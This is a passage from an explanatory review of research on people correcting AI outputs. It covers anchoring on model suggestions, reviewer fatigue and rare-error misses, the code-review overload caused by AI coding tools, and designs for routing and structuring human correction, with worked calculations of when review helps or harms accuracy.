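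In one study, the researchers labelled whether texts discussed an adversary's domestic politics. After they wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, the agreement between them (alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Memory and a shared understanding may have helped, because they had written the new rules themselves and were relabelling the same texts. But most of the recent models' labels also agreed more closely with theirs under the new rules, which suggests that the rules helped too. Two of the weaker models did worse with the longer instructions.

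Some texts remain ambiguous under any rules, so Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range for them instead of a single count. If 10 of 200 quotes clearly mention a theme and another 15 arguably do, the theme appears in 5% to 12.5% of quotes. A range would suit a theme whose count can vary from four to 19 depending on how people label it.

### Tasks with checkable answers

Reviewing suggestions can improve labels when annotators can check them against a source. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) tested this in six systematic reviews, which collect results from many published studies. One team extracted the data by hand, while in the assisted method a person checked data that Claude had extracted. Across 9,341 items, the checked data were 91.0% accurate and the manual data 89.0%. Missing items were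 the most common error with both methods. The assisted method also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. The gain over unaided work is small but clear, though the comparison doesn't show how much the human check added to Claude's output.

If a task is very easy, reviewers have no errors to fix. In a randomised trial, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, people extracted data about infectious diseases with complete accuracy whether or not they had a model's help. The model saved them an estimated 7.9 minutes, but the difference could be due to chance.

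Reviewers can also struggle to check an answer that is checkable in principle. For *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online participants to review greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Participants believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them and planted several kinds of error. Participants caught 82% of the mistyped figures and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category of emissions, but only 31% of those that broke a rule in the instructions.

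People who don't understand the rules can also reject correct answers. One figure was right, but participants had to know about two ways of calculating emissions from electricity to see this, and only 21% accepted it. Weak knowledge can therefore both lower the fix rate and raise the harm rate.

Overall, participants judged about 67% of the figures correctly. Accepting every figure would have scored 43%, because four of the seven that counted towards the score were wrong. With so many errors, even flawed review is worthwhile, but the same reviewers could easily make the output of a usually correct model less accurate.

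### Do trained annotators resist suggestions?

Professional annotators also seem to move towards a model's answers. In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) worked with assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs a regular comparison of search systems. The assessors grade each passage's relevance to a query from 0 to 3, and the organisers use the grades to rank the systems.

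For some queries, the assessors worked without help. For others, they saw only passages that GPT-4o had not judged irrelevant, which cut the number to grade by about 40%. For a third set, they also saw GPT-4o's grades for the remaining passages and could change them. The researchers compared the rankings from each set of grades with rankings based on GPT-4o's grades alone, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings are identical. On one common measure, the average correlation per query was 0.55 without help, 0.62 with the shorter list and 0.72 with the grades shown. Each condition covered different queries, so some of the difference may come from the queries themselves.

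The assessors changed many grades, lowering 182 passages from the top grade to the next one and raising 75 from "related" to the top grade. But when results were averaged over all queries, the rankings in all three conditions were about equally close to GPT-4o's, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.89, because differences on single queries largely cancelled out. The edited grades also didn't produce rankings noticeably closer to those from fully manual work than GPT-4o's grades did. An organiser who only wants to know which search system is best may therefore gain little from paying people to edit the grades. The edits may still help someone who needs the right grade for each passage.

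Belcavello and colleagues got a more favourable result with five trained annotators, who labelled 311 sentences from Brazilian television news. The labels described the kind of scene a word brings to mind, such as buying or selling. When the annotators revised a model's labels, they used a wider variety of labels than when they labelled from scratch, and covered about as much of the text. The model's unedited labels were considerably less varied and covered considerably less of the text.

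This result can be consistent with the one from the New York quotes, because Belcavello and colleagues counted how many different labels appeared in a document, not whether several people gave the same sentence the same label. A model can suggest labels that an annotator would not have thought of and still lead five annotators to choose the same one.

*Are manual annotations necessary for statutory interpretations retrieval?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 suggested labels to legal experts for sentences in court opinions about police stopping cars to look for drugs. The experts worked faster, and the suggestions did not harm the results or lead the experts to rely on them completely.

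Trained reviewers aren't necessarily more accurate than the model, though. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a model was consistently more accurate than linguists in training at labelling language that expresses an opinion, and about as good as a senior researcher. The study compared labels that the people and the model produced separately, and didn't test people correcting the model's labels. But if those trainees did so, they might well make the labels worse, as people often did in other tasks where the AI was better than they were.

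### What inconsistent corrections do to a trained model

A text classifier usually learns probabilities from the labels on similar texts. Suppose reviewers label 70% of nearly identical customer messages as questions about price and 30% as questions about product details. A well-trained classifier will give such a message roughly a 70% chance of being about price. It will still choose "price", but with less confidence than if the reviewers had agreed.

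Consistent mistakes are more dangerous than inconsistent corrections, which tend to weaken a model gradually as long as the right label remains the most common. If every reviewer accepts the wrong suggestion "product details", the classifier learns that label with full confidence and may then suggest it to the next group of reviewers. Beck and colleagues cite research that found annotators' errors were more systematic and less random when they worked from suggestions than when they worked alone.

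Tsymbalov (2025), in *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation*, tested the effect of wrong labels on a classifier that sorts messages to a company's support chat into about 250 categories. As he replaced more of the training labels with the most similar category, accuracy declined steadily, then fell rapidly after about 70% had been replaced. The earlier decline may have been slower because many messages fit more than one category, so the replacement was often still reasonable.

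Removing examples from the training data reduced accuracy faster than swapping their labels. Tsymbalov suggests that rare categories suffered most because they had few examples. Reviewers who wrongly discard examples of a rare category may therefore do more harm than those who confuse two similar categories. But these errors were simulated, and a real reviewer who habitually confuses the same two categories could do more damage than the simulated errors did on average.

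In an answer key, however, inconsistent labels make a good model look worse. If 10% of the key's labels are wrong at random, a model that labels every text correctly will score only 90%. Suggestions from the model have the opposite effect and make it look better than it is.

### Showing the suggestion after a first judgment

One way to use a model without anchoring annotators is to show its answer only after they have recorded their own. The language-learning company Duolingo did this to label sentences by who could plausibly say them, so that a child character in its app doesn't talk about having grandchildren. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026), in *WhoSaidIt*, describe the process:

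1. A model looks for patterns in a sample of existing labels, and experts use these to write clearer guidelines.
2. The model labels a larger sample, and the team selects sentences for relabelling, about two-thirds of them cases where the model disagrees with the existing labels.
3. An annotator labels these sentences again without seeing the model's answers.
4. A senior expert reviews some of the remaining disagreements, and changes the annotator's label only if there is clear evidence against it.

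The model helped find labels that people had missed. Judged by the final labels, the original annotators were rarely wrong when they applied a label, but for most categories they often found only about half of the sentences that needed it. For instance, they overlooked an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which suggests that the speaker is vegetarian. The model also made mistakes, such as labelling a speaker as a parent because the sentence mentioned someone else's mother.

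The figure of about half exaggerates how much annotators normally miss, because the team had selected sentences on which the model and the annotators disagreed, and the new guidelines had changed some of the right answers. Gao and colleagues also didn't compare their process with one in which annotators saw the suggestions first, so they can't show how much anchoring their process prevented.

Comparing annotations with a language model's answers can reveal human errors even after careful checking. *Large language models can extract metadata for annotation of human neuroimaging publications* (Turner, Appaji and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in which people recorded scanner settings from 44 brain imaging papers and checked them in three to five rounds. Comparing the results with GPT-4o's answers then revealed two more human errors. In another case, the annotators had recorded a scanner's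 magnetic field as 3 tesla, while GPT-4o gave the more precise figure of 2.89, which appeared elsewhere in the same paper.

Showing the suggestion only after people have labeled every item saves little time in the first stage. The work in the second stage depends on how often the model and the annotators disagree. Turner and colleagues had only 35 mismatches to examine among 792 possible values, and they could look up the answers in the papers. For the New York quotes, the unassisted majority did not choose 60% of GPT-4's labels. Someone would have had to reconsider all of those quotes, which often had no definite answer.

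## Reviewer fatigue: long sessions, rare errors and AI-written code

Annotators, radiologists and translators repeat much the same check many times a day, and managers often blame fatigue when these reviewers miss errors. The word covers three different problems. Attention can decline during a session (the vigilance decrement). Reviewers also miss errors because errors are rare, even when they have just started work (the low-prevalence effect). Overload occurs when more work arrives than anyone has time to read. A break may restore a reviewer's attention, but it doesn't make errors more common, and it leaves less time to clear a backlog.

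People can also miss errors for other reasons. The doctors who missed most of the faulty AI-drafted messages had only 18 drafts to edit, four of them faulty, so neither a long session nor rare errors can explain their results.

### Declining attention in long sessions

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers noticed fewer German submarines the longer they were on watch, and the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the test Mackworth designed. Participants watched a pointer that moved round a plain white surface in equal steps, one per second. Twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once in 100 movements, the pointer skipped a step, and participants had to report each skip. Some watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them.

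Accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half hour of a two-hour session and then more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of the research. A half-hour break restored performance completely. A telephone message telling participants to try harder also improved performance sharply, though the interruption may have mattered more than the encouragement. In Klein and Feltmate's *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a history of the field, interruptions reduced the decline but urging people to pay attention did not.

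Psychologists usually analyse such results with signal detection theory, which separates two reasons for missing a target. Observers may become less able to tell targets from everything else (a loss of sensitivity), or they may demand stronger evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion). A reviewer of AI outputs who adopts a stricter criterion changes fewer outputs of every kind, so the fix rate and the harm rate both fall. A reviewer who loses sensitivity fixes fewer errors but is at least as likely as before to spoil a correct output.

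Over long sessions, observers seem both to lose sensitivity and to become stricter about what they report. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1995 analysis of 138 experimental conditions, in which sensitivity declined by an average of 0.71 times the random variation in scores. But observers in these experiments often make almost no false reports, even at the start. If they become stricter, they make fewer correct reports, but their false reports can't fall much further, so the usual formulas show a loss of sensitivity that may not be real. Observers who briefly stop looking can produce the same misleading result.

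The clock test also differs from most review work because each skip lasted only a moment, while an AI-drafted message or a scan stays on the screen until the reviewer has finished with it. An influential 1971 review concluded that detection doesn't decline when targets stay in view. That conclusion may be too strong for very long sessions. In *Effects of the Interaction Between Time-on-Task and Task Load on Response Lapses*, people's lapses on a 110-minute test increased significantly after 90 minutes, especially when the task was demanding.

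The largest study of real work, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024), found that performance improved during long sessions. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues analysed decisions by 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women in England. Over 200 cases without a break of at least 20 minutes, the share of women the experts recalled for more tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%, and the average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds. The number of cancers found did not change significantly, so the experts were mainly raising fewer false alarms.

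For about half of the women, two experts read each batch in opposite orders, and recalls fell over the session for both experts, so easier cases later in the session don't explain the result. The pattern also held within sessions of every length, so it doesn't come from quicker experts choosing longer sessions.

However, the study doesn't rule out a modest loss of detection. The researchers estimated that the odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 for every five extra cases, with a plausible range of 0.994 to 1.0008. Compounded over 200 cases, that range runs from 21% lower odds to 3% higher. Over the first 100 cases, the central estimate is that the odds fall by about 4%. This is close to the result of a Norwegian study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues contrast with their own, in which radiologists found 5% fewer cancers over 100 cases.

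In the Norwegian study, that decline was 0.2 fewer cancers found per 1,000 women, with 10 fewer false alarms per 1,000. Overall accuracy therefore rose, but the change did more good than harm only if missing a cancer is less than 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

These experts were examining images, not correcting an AI's drafts. Reviewers of AI output often share two of their advantages, working at their own pace and keeping the material in view. But the experts each read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year and knew what they were looking for, whereas a person checking an AI-written note has to watch for many kinds of error in fluent text. The screening results are a good reason not to assume that long sessions ruin review, but they can't be used to estimate fix and harm rates for correcting AI output.

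### When late-shift review stops paying

Suppose a reviewer fixes 60% of wrong outputs (c) at the start of a shift but only 30% by the end, and spoils 2% of right ones (h) throughout. The break-even share of wrong outputs, h/(c + h), rises from 0.02/0.62, or 3.2%, to 0.02/0.32, or 6.25%. If 5% of outputs are wrong, the reviewer improves overall accuracy at the start of the shift but lowers it by the end.

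| Time of shift | Fix rate | Harm rate | Break-even share of wrong outputs | Net change per 1,000 outputs, 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 2% | 3.2% | +11 |
| End, harm rate unchanged | 30% | 2% | 6.25% | −4 |
| End, harm rate also halved | 30% | 1% | 3.2% | +5.5 |

If the reviewer simply became stricter about making changes, as in the last row, review would achieve half as much as at the start but would still be worthwhile. An organisation that measures only missed errors can't tell which of the two end-of-shift rows applies.

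If the harm rate stays at 2% and the fix rate falls steadily over an eight-hour shift, review stops improving accuracy when the fix rate reaches 38%, just under six hours in. For a shift of 1,000 outputs, stopping then would give a net gain of about 4 correct outputs instead of 3.5. That difference is tiny, and the two hours saved would probably be worth more.

### Missing errors because they are rare

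In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested how people search for rare targets in artificial baggage-screening images. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that their participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. In searches like these, people miss rare targets even when they can look for as long as they want.

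The leading explanation is that people who expect to find nothing demand more evidence before calling something a target and stop searching sooner. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to distinguish targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that publication bias has exaggerated the average. Professionals were no less affected than novices.

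Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in the title of their paper, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. If they are right, mind wandering may be part of the reason reviewers miss errors both when errors are rare and when sessions are long, and restoring attention could help in both cases.

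Radiologists show a similar effect at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old cases, half of them with cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer to only about 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read just those 100 cases in a single session, so the share was 50%.

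The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their normal work and 12% in the later session. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in normal work were found by all six radiologists in the later session. False alarms were less common in normal work, at 20% compared with 27%, though this difference could be due to chance. The comparison isn't perfect, because the later readings took place in a laboratory and the radiologists knew they were in a study. But they presumably had more reason to be careful in normal work, when they believed the patients were waiting for results.

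A particular kind of error can be much rarer than errors overall. An AI might make some error in 5% of its drafts but reverse the meaning of a sentence in only one draft in 1,000. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who regularly finds an AI's common errors could still be poor at catching reversed meanings.

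However, the effect doesn't cancel the benefit of a better model. Suppose a new model cuts the share of wrong outputs from 10% to 1%, and reviewers then miss 30% of errors instead of 15%. The number of errors left in 1,000 outputs still falls from 15 to 3. The review becomes less valuable, though, because it fixes only 7 errors instead of 85.

### Breaks, batch size and feedback

Breaks have helped in some experiments on attention but not in others. Klein and Feltmate describe one in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline in attention. In *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, by contrast, people did a 40-minute task with a break before the last ten minutes, and their sensitivity after the break was still lower than in the first ten minutes.

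Evidence from real work gives little support for compulsory short sessions. European rules limit airport baggage screeners to about 20–30 minutes of continuous viewing. In a study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues review, screeners who worked for up to 60 minutes and could choose when to stop detected as many simulated threats as those who worked for 20 minutes, but there was some sign of a decline among screeners who had to process images quickly.

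For the English mammogram readers, shorter batches could have made the results worse. Their recall rate rose again after a break of at least 20 minutes, then fell over the next batch. A rough calculation from the published rates suggests that reading 200 cases in five batches of 40 would produce about five more recalls per 1,000 women than reading them without a break. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend letting experts choose the length of their sessions, up to 200 cases. The original trial also found that cancer detection didn't improve when the second expert read each batch in reverse order so that the two wouldn't be tired during the same cases.

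Feedback has opposite effects on the two problems. It reduced or eliminated the decline over time in Mackworth's experiments, but in searches for rare targets, Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every answer increased the shift towards a stricter criterion by about 0.97 standard deviations. Nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. Summaries after a block of trials had no reliable effect, but all the evidence on them came from one publication.

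Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies for the low-prevalence effect, including slower responses and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was short bursts of trials in which targets were common and participants received feedback, with no feedback the rest of the time. The bursts also increased false alarms, so in a review of AI outputs they might raise both the fix rate and the harm rate.

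Other researchers have misled participants about how many targets they were missing. In one experiment with mammograms, exaggerating the number of misses made participants too willing to report cancer, reversing the usual effect. Employers could not realistically keep deceiving their reviewers, but the result supports the idea that expectations cause much of the problem. Planted test cases can change expectations more honestly, although *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people check each case.

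A simpler remedy is to let people take back an answer. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) found that when targets are rare, people respond faster and miss more of them, but catch many of these misses if they can correct their last response. An undo button could therefore help a reviewer who notices an error just after approving a draft, though not one who never notices it.

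### Overload in reviewing AI-written code

A reviewer can be overloaded without being tired. Suppose a software developer has five hours a week to review colleagues' code, enough for ten changes at half an hour each. If 20 changes arrive, the developer can read ten properly and approve the rest unread, skim all 20, or let a queue build up. If a proper reading catches 60% of the errors in a change, reading half of the changes catches 30% of all errors. Skimming all 20 at 15 minutes each is better only if it catches more than 30%.

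AI coding tools have put software teams in this position. Developers usually submit their work as pull requests, proposed changes that a colleague reviews before they become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that sells business software and gives its engineers AI coding tools without usage limits. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

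Output per developer doubled by the tenth month. He et al. attribute at least a 1.5-fold increase to AI, based on comparing developers who used it more with those who used it less in the same months. The rest of the rise affected everyone at once, so they couldn't tell how much of it AI had caused. Because more developers were also submitting pull requests, the company's total grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The changes also became longer.

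| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests tripled, and the share that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number without human review rose roughly ninefold. Human reviews also seem to have become less thorough. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers who approve without comment may still have read the code, since there may have been nothing to correct or an AI reviewer may already have raised the problem.

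The study measured how long pull requests took to get through the process, not how long people spent reading them. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a written human comment took more than about 63 hours. This threshold peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company kept up by having more changes bypass human reviewers, not by reviewing each one faster.

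Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion than similar-sized ones by the same developer in the same month. They also received about 9% more human comments. Reviewers may have found them harder to assess, but they may also have involved different kinds of work.

The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) earlier changes fell slightly, even though people reviewed code less thoroughly. Developers also didn't revert a larger share of changes after they started using AI. AI reviewers may have caught the serious errors people no longer looked for, human review may have been preventing few such errors anyway, or the AI tools may have been writing better code by the end.

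Reverts are also a crude measure of quality. They capture a fault only if someone notices it and undoes the whole change instead of fixing it. They miss code that works but is hard to maintain, and faults that appear after the study ends. He and colleagues estimate that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Developers may have used their extra capacity to fix old bugs, or they may have been fixing new ones that review had missed. The data can't show which, though developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. The results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but not against a gradual decline.

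This company was unusually favourable to AI, so others may see a smaller increase in code, but reviewers elsewhere are under pressure too. He et al. cite a 2026 study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers, who submitted about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when they used AI most. Other research they cite found that AI-assisted programming left maintenance to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers, and that projects accepted changes written by AI agents less often than other changes. Rejected changes still take reviewers' time, so counting only merged pull requests understates their workload.

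## Designing the correction step

An organisation that has people correct an AI's output must decide which outputs they see, what they see first, how much they may change, who does the correcting and how to check the result. Researchers have tested options for most of these choices but have rarely compared them directly. In the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024, people working with an AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. In those three, the combination did slightly better on average than the better of the two alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

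Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. They found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Without eight outlying experiments, the gap was 0.20. Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, but this finding is exploratory because those experiments may have differed from the rest in other ways.

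The losses may partly reflect how researchers run these experiments. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases without practice, and researchers told participants the right answers as they went along in only 10 of the papers. Participants who had both this feedback and the AI's explanations tended to outperform the better of person and AI alone by 0.30 standard deviations, though the plausible range included zero. Those with explanations but no feedback fell short of the same benchmark by 0.31. No study randomly varied the feedback, so it may not be the cause. But many reviewers also work without anyone telling them which of their edits were right.

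### Which outputs people review

Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, 5% of them wrong, and the 20% with the lowest model confidence contain 60% of the errors. Suppose also that reviewers fix 60% of the wrong outputs they see and introduce errors into 4% of the right ones.

| Outputs reviewed | Wrong before review | Repaired | Spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 500 (5%) | 300 | 380 | −80 |
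| Least certain 2,000 | 300 (15%) | 180 | 68 | +112 |
| Other 8,000 | 200 (2.5%) | 120 | 312 | −192 |

Reviewing everything reduces the number of correct outputs by 80, while reviewing only the uncertain fifth increases it by 112 and takes about a fifth of the work. At these fix and harm rates, review breaks even when 6.25% of outputs are wrong. The error rate is well above that in the uncertain fifth and well below it in the rest, but the unreviewed outputs still contain 200 errors.

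The gain depends on how well the model's confidence predicts its accuracy. If the two were unrelated, the least certain fifth of outputs would contain only 100 errors, and reviewing that fifth would leave 16 fewer outputs correct. In this example, review helps only if the least certain fifth contains more than a quarter of all the errors.

A review queue can also be too long even when its average error rate is high enough for review to improve accuracy overall. If the 1,000 least certain outputs contain 250 errors and the next 1,000 contain 50, reviewing both groups adds a net 112 correct outputs, even though reviewing the second group loses a net eight.

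Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested routing of this kind in an online fact-checking experiment, in which participants judged whether statements were true or false with help from GPT-4o. The researchers first measured how often participants were right when shown each level of the AI's confidence, and compared this with the AI's own accuracy at that level. For example, if a well-calibrated AI gives a 95% probability that a statement is true, its answer is right 95% of the time. If people who see that figure are right only 90% of the time, the AI should decide those cases alone.

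People did significantly worse than the AI where it was confident, so the best policy was to let the AI decide those cases and send the uncertain ones to people, along with its probability. In a second round, the researchers tested five policies, and they had predicted each one's accuracy to within 1.6 percentage points. Sending the uncertain cases to people was significantly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. However, showing people the AI's probability for those cases made no detectable difference, so almost all the benefit came from dividing the cases. Seeing the probability did help when people had to decide every case, and a signal with only three levels worked about as well.

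A better model leaves less for people to do. When Agarwal and colleagues re-estimated the results with GPT-5.6 Sol in place of GPT-4o, the best policy sent a much smaller but still substantial share of statements to people, and it was only negligibly more accurate than full automation.

An organisation can also learn from past reviews which outputs need attention. Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, train a small model to predict whether an editor would change an output. They prove that, with a limited budget, the best rule is to send the editor any output whose probability of needing a change exceeds a threshold. The threshold is higher for outputs that take longer to check, such as long reports. On four sets of questions, their predictor generally missed fewer errors than a large language model used to select outputs for review. But the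 "edits" came from answer keys. A predictor trained on human edits would also learn to predict editors' needless changes.

Contradictions in an algorithm's output may also help people decide when to override it. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a field experiment on loan applications in which evaluators working with an algorithm did better than either alone in all four versions of the task. The evaluators added significantly more value when they used such contradictions to decide when to override the algorithm.

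### What the reviewer sees first

Seeing the AI's answer first pulls reviewers towards it, so a designer may ask them to give their own judgment first. Noti and Chen (2023), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested whether people should then always see the AI's answer. In their online experiment, 1,096 people estimated the risk that each of 50 defendants would break their release terms. Everyone made their own prediction first. Some participants then always saw an algorithm's prediction and could revise their own. Others saw it only when a separate model, trained on earlier participants' predictions, predicted that it would be more accurate than theirs.

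The score in the table is 1 minus the average squared error, so higher is better. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80.

| When participants saw the algorithm's prediction | Score | False alarms among those who complied | Misses among those who broke their terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 52.6% | 36.3% |
| Always | 0.770 | 38.0% | 41.8% |
| When the model expected it to help | 0.781 | 22.9% | 51.4% |
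| Only when it really was more accurate | 0.825 | 19.6% | 37.5% |

Selective advice produced better predictions than constant advice, although participants saw it in only 37% of cases. Participants accepted selective advice 74% of the time and constant advice 31% of the time. Another group, shown advice at random times, accepted it 68% of the time, so people seem to take advice more seriously when it is rare. The last row of the table is a theoretical limit, because it requires knowing the outcome in advance.

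Selective advice also raised the share of misses by almost ten points, so a court that worried more about offences on release than about needless detention might prefer constant advice, despite its lower score. Asking people for their own judgment first also takes time. It suits a risk estimate that takes a minute, but a translator who had to translate a page before seeing the machine's version would save no time.

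Reviewers also need to know which information the algorithm already uses. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* found that participants gave the algorithm much the same weight whether or not they had information it lacked. Suppose an algorithm forecasts sales of 100 units, and a planner always settles halfway between that figure and their own. For one product, the planner has no extra information but guesses 120, so the final forecast of 110 only adds noise. For another, the planner knows about a promotion that will add 40 units and forecasts 140. The final forecast is 120, which includes only half of the increase.

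The researchers tested two remedies. Telling participants which inputs the algorithm used reduced their prediction error by 25%, even though they couldn't see how it combined the inputs. Another experiment steered participants away from averaging, so that they departed from the algorithm only because of their private information, and this reduced the error by 34%. A company could apply the idea by having the planner start from 100 and enter "+40, promotion" as a separate line. This takes very little effort, but a planner at work may find it harder than a participant to tell real information from a hunch.

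### How much the reviewer may change

Some organisations let staff make small changes to an algorithm's output because staff would otherwise refuse to use the algorithm. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to forecast school students' percentile ranks in a maths test. Participants could rely on their own forecasts or on a statistical model that was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they couldn't change the model's forecasts, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

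The size of the allowed adjustment had little effect on how many people chose the model. In a later experiment, 47% chose it when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5 and 68% with a limit of 2. People also used only part of what they were allowed. With the limit of 10, those who chose the model moved its forecasts by an average of 5 percentiles.

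The adjustments themselves did not make the forecasts more accurate. Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned 818 people to use the model unchanged, adjust it by up to 10 percentiles or adjust it freely. Free adjustment produced significantly larger errors than no adjustment, and limited adjustment fell in between. For a second round of forecasts, participants chose their own method. The average error was 17.9 percentiles with limited adjustment, 18.2 with the unchanged model, 20.3 with free adjustment and 24.5 for people who ignored the model. These groups were self-selected, but limited adjustment appears to reduce accuracy very little. Allowing it makes sense if staff would otherwise ignore the model, but not if the organisation can use the model's forecasts directly.

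The participants had no information that the model lacked. Where reviewers do have such information, a limit on the size of changes would block the most valuable ones. Large cuts were among planners' most useful adjustments in the four-company study. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that these reviewers might instead make a limited number of changes of any size. In their experiments, where participants had no extra information, this did not consistently improve accuracy. They did not test a limit that reviewers could exceed by recording a reason.

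A strict limit on corrections could reduce profits, as a field experiment at an American chain of car-parts shops suggests. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, letting people adjust the forecasts that fed an ordering algorithm raised profits by 4.92% on average, with larger gains for products with high margins or little sales history. By contrast, in the consumer-goods experiment by Revilla and colleagues, human intervention did the most harm to forecasts for new products. The results may differ because one study measured profit and the other accuracy. Staff may also know more about demand for a new car part than planners know about demand for a newly launched consumer product.

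Alternatively, the person can supply information while a formula determines the size of the change, as in the debiasing of planners' forecasts. The same introduction describes eight experiments on stock orders in which a method of this kind outperformed both the managers' own orders and the algorithm's.

### Who corrects

People who have already formed a view are poor judges of advice that contradicts it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose giving the decision to someone else, in what they call a hybrid confirmation tree:

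1. A person and the AI judge the case independently, and the person does not see the AI's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without AI advice, and that answer decides.

The researchers compared the tree with ordinary AI advice on ten existing datasets, which held over 41,000 human decisions on matters such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and rearrest. They paired the recorded judgments of people who had worked without AI and calculated what the tree would have decided. The tree was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and 4.45 points overall. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, so 100 cases would take 122 to 149 human judgments instead of 100. A live trial might go differently. For instance, the first person might take less care knowing that someone else could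 settle the case.

The tree did better because it accepted more of the AI's right answers. When the AI was right and the first person disagreed, people who saw the AI's advice switched to its answer only 34% of the time, whereas an independent second person sided with it 71% of the time. But when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, people who saw the advice kept their own answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. The tree still did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases, but it is a poor choice for an organisation that mainly wants to catch the AI's errors.

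The tree works as a majority vote between two people and the AI. If each person is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, the tree is right 91% of the time. With people this accurate, the tree beats the AI alone as long as the AI's accuracy is below about 94%. If the people are right only 70% of the time, that limit falls to about 84%. In one dataset of hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. By the same calculation, the tree would be right about 69% of the time, so a firm with that model would get much better accuracy by using the model alone. Advice with an explanation beat the tree in three of 16 comparisons, all on this dataset.

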